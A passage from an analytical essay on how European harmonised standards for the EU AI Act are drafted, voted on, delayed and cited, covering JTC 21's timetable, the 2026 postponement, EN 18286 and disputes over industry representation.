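The Act already requires someone to judge the residual risk, and without a standard that will usually be the provider with its lawyers. The Commission could issue "common specifications", interim rules that Article 41 allows when standards are late, but by July 2025 it had not publicly indicated any plan to do so. A standards committee can improve on the provider acting alone, without settling the moral question itself, by specifying whom the provider must consult and what evidence it must show.

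How well this works depends on how strict the standard is. The draft defines "proxies", such as advocacy groups and independent experts, who represent the people likely to be affected, and a note under "consultation" describes consultation as "useful" for bringing different views into the acceptability criteria. This is much weaker than "shall", which would require the provider of the hiring tool to consult people from group B before choosing between the three versions, rather than just consider consulting them.

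## From draft to legal effect: votes, delays and who takes part

A working group's finished draft can still change a good deal, because the national standards bodies comment and vote on it and the Commission reviews the result. Pouget and colleagues, in an overview that Holtman updated with Emborg, divide the process into six steps: the Commission's request, drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication, and assessment followed by citation.

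### From the request to the formal vote

The delivery date can be unrealistic from the start. The Commission discusses a draft request with the standards bodies and others, and representatives of the EU governments must approve it. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but according to Pouget and colleagues, standards bodies usually accept, even when they doubt they can deliver on time. Drafting then takes as long as the experts need to reach consensus.

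At the enquiry, the national bodies collect comments on the complete draft, and these often conflict. For example, one country might want prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard, to require providers to consult the people affected, while another wants to delete every mention of consultation. The experts could compromise by writing "should", which providers may ignore. They could reject one country's comment, but that country may then vote "no" in the formal vote and force another round of drafting. They could also remove the topic, but the standard might then fall short of the Commission's request. If the comments are very negative, the experts may have to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry.

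Countries that vote "yes" in the formal vote can still comment, but they should only propose minor edits. A country that wants a larger change therefore has to ask for it during the enquiry.

### Publication and the Commission's review

CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually by putting it on sale. For some laws, the Commission pays outside consultants to check standards before it cites them, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials did a trial review of all the drafts. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope.

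The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that a cross-disciplinary team judge residual risk. A strict reviewer might reject a clause requiring such a team, because it would be about the company's competence. The same reviewer could object that prEN 18228 leaves room for arbitrary choices, because each provider sets its own criteria. But the Commission probably doesn't apply the checklist rigidly, since the first standard it cited for the Act is about how a provider organises its work.

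After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that it does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How the timetable slipped

Nearly every new estimate of when the standards would be ready was later than the one before:

| Date of estimate | Who gave it | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
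| May 2023 | The Commission, in its first request | 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The chair of JTC 21 | End of 2025 |
| November 2024 | The chair of JTC 21 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Much of 2025, and partly 2026 for some standards |
| May 2025 | An internal JTC 21 timeline, according to the press | Most standards shortly after 2 August 2026, full coverage much later |
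| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Fourth quarter of 2026 for the key standards |

Missing the 30 April 2025 deadline had no automatic consequences for JTC 21, and the request remained in effect. The more important date was 2 August 2026, when the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply. (The overview gives October 2026 in one passage, but the date in the law is August.) Pouget and colleagues point out that standards bodies had also struggled to deliver on time for the EU's rules on medical devices and radio equipment.

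### The speed-up measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted an "exceptional package of measures". They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, the experts would address the enquiry comments in its next version.

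The second measure makes it much less risky for the experts to ignore a comment. Normally, they know that a country whose comment they reject can still vote "no" in the formal vote. Without that vote, a country has to decide at the enquiry whether to block the whole draft or accept it and hope the next version is better. A mistake that several countries noticed could end up in the published standard. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers who followed it, including the mistake, would get a presumption of conformity.

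The small drafting group raises a different concern, because the experts already active in 2025 were mostly people who could afford years of unpaid meetings, or whose employers could. CEN and CENELEC answer that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. This is a fair answer on the drafting group, because the working groups and the public can still comment. It is less convincing on the formal vote, because an open enquiry is of limited use to people whose comments have to wait for the next version.

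### The 2026 amendment

In May 2025 the press reported that the Commission was considering whether to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act, and in June Poland proposed a pause. In November the Commission included amendments to the Act in a wider package to simplify digital rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) said the package was unlikely to affect JTC 21's work significantly.

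The legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators attribute the delay to JTC 21's late standards, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

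For some systems, the postponement will last much longer than 16 months. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under these rules, the hiring tool from the earlier example could therefore stay on the market after December 2027 with its higher error rate for group B.

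Holtman had expected gaps in the standards to keep some systems off the EU market, because nobody knows how to verify those systems. In 2026 the standards were missing for a more ordinary reason, and legislators postponed the date instead of making companies comply without them. This doesn't refute his argument, but it suggests that when many companies have no standard to follow, they may get the law postponed.

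### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete all six steps. It covers how AI system providers in any sector should set up and maintain quality management.

The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the sales record for CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026). The record for the final text, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the committee apparently did not use the new shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The policy database Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

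The Commission accepts that the 2024 court ruling on public access covers the standards it has cited, so people should now be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission without buying it.

Pouget and colleagues correctly judged in mid-2025 that the full set of standards was unlikely to be ready that October. They cited an internal timeline under which most of the standards would be finished shortly after 2 August 2026. That timeline was too optimistic, as CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard by that date.

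EN 18286 took just under a year from enquiry to citation. At the same speed, prEN 18228, which went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, would be cited in April 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have about seven months before the rules apply, though Pouget and colleagues thought they should ideally have about a year. The April date may be optimistic, because the German standards body was still taking comments in November. The Commission may also have to extend its request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

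### Common specifications

The Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 instead of waiting indefinitely for the committee. Like cited standards, these give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

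Five months later, the legislators gave the "delayed availability" of common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, although the Commission had not planned to write any such specifications.

The Commission's reluctance is understandable. It says it values the standards process because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. Its officials would have to write detailed technical rules without that consensus, in a field where more than 200 experts had already struggled. Guidance is easier to produce, but a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

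### Who takes part

Unpaid work, travel costs and committee fees favour large companies, but it is surprisingly difficult to establish how strongly they are represented.

For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others whom colleagues named in posts or who appeared in other online sources. They found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
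|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each, while most European companies had one.

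Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to assume a bias in who mentions the committee online, but I expect one, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their membership. The missing people could also change the result, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 experts, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were.

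The Commission has given two different answers about who takes part. In its written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory for the report, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The later answer relies on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

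The results may differ because membership changed between the questionnaire and the LinkedIn search, and probably also because the two used different categories. Someone like Holtman, an independent researcher with his own firm, could count as an "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultant in the LinkedIn search.

### Influence beyond the numbers

An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards, so a head count would not show who has influence. The few civil society experts are very active and believe they are making a positive difference in the working groups.

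They have less influence over the votes, which the national bodies cast. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry. A multinational can also join the committees of several countries. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands and voiced similar opinions, and who all had the same line manager.

Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the start. Holtman's style guide could help people without such a policy at this stage.

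Neither of the two disputes that Corporate Europe Observatory describes in most detail ended the way the large companies reportedly wanted. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, big US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. prEN 18228 also leaves out the ISO/IEC definition of risk, which the same expert thought would let companies balance profit against human rights. So large companies can fail to get the text they want, at least when it conflicts with the Act and the Commission opposes it. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that such delays were intentional, but nobody has shown that they were.

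The Commission defends the role of industry by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also funds the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Their average yearly funding ranges from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and covers all their standards work, not just AI. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. That may be true, but a committee with many kinds of participants could still have a majority from industry.

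Holtman and Emborg are more reserved about this than Corporate Europe Observatory. In their overview, they mention criticism that the process is closed, that well-resourced technology companies dominate it and that bad-faith actors can hijack it, but they attribute this criticism to others and do not say whether it is correct. They themselves write that the process is meant to produce trusted and democratic outcomes. They also write that the question of whether it suits digital technologies is particularly relevant to AI, which is complex and sometimes controversial.

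### Transparency and reform

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) set out what Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted from the Commission. It was published on 27 November 2026, two days after the inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint ended. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. The Commission argued in February that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it may resist publishing drafts and minutes. Publishing the experts' affiliations would be a smaller step, but it would at least show when several speakers have the same employer.

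The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs the whole standards system. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could also use interim results to help show that a product complies. Writing for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, Adach welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

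Smaller firms would get better representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Pouget and colleagues report that when the Commission collected views on reform in 2023, many of those who wanted major changes asked for more participants from outside industry, such as independent academics, and often for more money to support them. This would make the outcome more democratic and give committees enough people to finish on time.

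A standard that took four years would have missed the AI Act's original deadline. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation and was still late. The legislators had allowed only two years between the Act's entry into force and the date when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.
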